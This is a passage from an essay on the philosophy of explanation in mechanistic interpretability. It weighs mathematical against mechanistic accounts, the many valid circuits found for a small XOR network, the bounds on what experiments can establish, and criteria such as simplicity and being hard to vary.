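Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, doubt that mathematics alone explains even the narrower facts. They reverse Lange's examples. In one reversed example, the supposed explanation for why Mary didn't have 23 strawberries is that she divided her strawberries equally among her three children, and 23 is not divisible by three. The argument is valid and uses the same arithmetic, but it only gives us a reason to believe that she didn't have 23,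 without explaining how many she had. Lange's original direction is explanatory because of the causal fact that the children's portions come from the pile.

They add that at least some mechanistic explanations would become mathematical if we assumed enough of the facts in asking the question. For example, if we take as given a flagpole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left to explain the shadow's length. According to Povich's *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, Lange replied in 2018 that his account can exclude the reversed examples.

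The objection applies to linear algebra whether or not that reply succeeds, because the algebra works equally well in both directions. Twelve equally spaced points on a circle have a circulant Gram matrix, and a circulant Gram matrix dominated by its slowest pair of waves places twelve points near a circle. The explanation runs only from the word counts to the circle, because training takes the counts as input and produces the vectors. Karkada and colleagues supported this direction by changing the counts and observing the effect on the order of the months.

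The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds for a pattern that all systems of some kind must share, but it does not explain why a particular system is of that kind or what the pattern does there. Craver and Povich accept that every mechanism operates within mathematical limits, and Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, argues that causal and mathematical explanations can support each other. We need both kinds of explanation to understand how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Algebra accounts for the ripples in its curve of character counts, and the attention heads that compare this curve with the line width are a mechanism.

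### Many circuits for one behaviour

The clock and pizza algorithms both add correctly and use circles, which shows why a mechanism has to exclude its rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations would remain if researchers could check them all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

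They first found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in all. In a separate search, they started from an algorithm and looked for units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

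A single unit can have several such interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". Each unit with several interpretations increases the number of possible combinations.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

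Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some of these conflicts are only about labels. For example, the unit that adds its inputs is neither an OR gate nor an AND gate, and a description that kept all three of its values would remove the disagreement over which one to call it. The circuit search also tests whether a set of units can compute XOR after everything else is removed, which does not establish that the intact network relies on those units. The counts are therefore strong evidence that the usual tests accept too many explanations, but weaker evidence that the network has no single mechanism.

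A fuller account can also reconcile explanations that seem to conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication as inconsistent with each other, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found a circuit that explained the observations behind both.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because sparsity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and make the same predictions.

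Researchers can still establish more limited claims. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims a finite experiment can settle. Their central quantity, D, is the average evidence per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, establishing the claim with an error rate of α takes on average at least

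ln(1/α) / D

trials. For an error rate of 5% and a D of 0.01, that is about 300.

One of their examples is a pair of small networks, one recurrent and one a simple chain, that produce identical outputs for every input at a fixed delay. D is 0 for experiments that observe only those outputs. Recording one internal unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials on average.

He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. This is compatible with the enormous counts for XOR because the claims are modest. For example, "At most three heads carry the answer" is true if any set of three heads does so, and establishing it does not show which set the model relies on or how those heads work.

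### New inputs and new networks

A mechanism that is real in one network may be absent from another that behaves identically. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether they had read an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose activations, when replaced with those from another input, changed the output to match that input more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five other models with the same architecture needed two each.

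In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what researchers can expect to carry over from one model to another. A component might have the same function in both models, emerge at the same point in training, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way or correspond to the same region of weight space. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from several random starting points. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied more. The study measured where the heads attend, which is not enough to establish what they do.

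A mechanism can be correct for one network even if it fails in another. For example, finding pizza networks did not show that Nanda and colleagues had misdescribed clock networks. Success across many networks is also weaker evidence for a mechanism than it may seem. The facts of linear algebra hold in every network, so a redescription of them will often generalise better than a real mechanism.

New inputs to the same network are a better test. An account of how a network computes should also apply to inputs that weren't used to develop the account, including unusual ones. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaking met this standard. It led them to insert "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break.

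### Explanatory virtues and practical questions

When more than one explanation remains, researchers still have to choose among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set minimum conditions for an explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain from input to output, and make testable predictions. Its intermediate steps must also match the network's, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

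*Evaluating Explanations* adds virtues from the philosophy of science for choosing among explanations that meet these conditions. It gives most weight to simplicity, to success on data that researchers didn't have when they formed the explanation, and to being hard to vary. It finds that current methods neglect simplicity, general principles and the ability to connect separate observations. It considers compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account.

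An explanation is hard to vary if no small change can make it fit contrary data. The shared drive circuit fails this test, because the experimenter would have reported an "opponent circuit" if the correlation had been negative. But the formal version of the test is weaker. It scores an explanation by the log probability it gives to the existing data minus the explanation's complexity, then checks whether any small change would raise the score. For positively correlated neurons, switching to an opponent circuit would lower the score, so the formal test does not detect that the explanation could have been changed to fit a negative correlation.

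Under the framework, appealing to general principles, such as those of linear algebra, counts in an explanation's favor, but a general law without a causal chain is not a mechanistic explanation. This is close to Craver and Povich's position. It also fits the circle of months, where the algebra explains nothing about a real model without the facts about text and training.

On a more pragmatic view, the choice depends on what we want to know. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) describes choosing which components to represent, and in how much detail, as fundamentally pragmatic. If an explanation is a model that we judge by the questions it helps us answer, several of the XOR circuits could be acceptable for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable if researchers say in advance what they want to predict or control.

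Even on this view, a redescription is not a mechanism. An experimenter can use principal components to compress recordings of two neurons without asking how the neurons are connected, but needs a claim about the wiring to predict what happens to neuron 2 when neuron 1 is made to fire 10 more spikes. If the experimenter takes "shared drive" to mean a common input and no connection between the neurons, the prediction is that neuron 2 does not change. The covariance matrix does not imply that prediction, which would be wrong if neuron 1 drives neuron 2.
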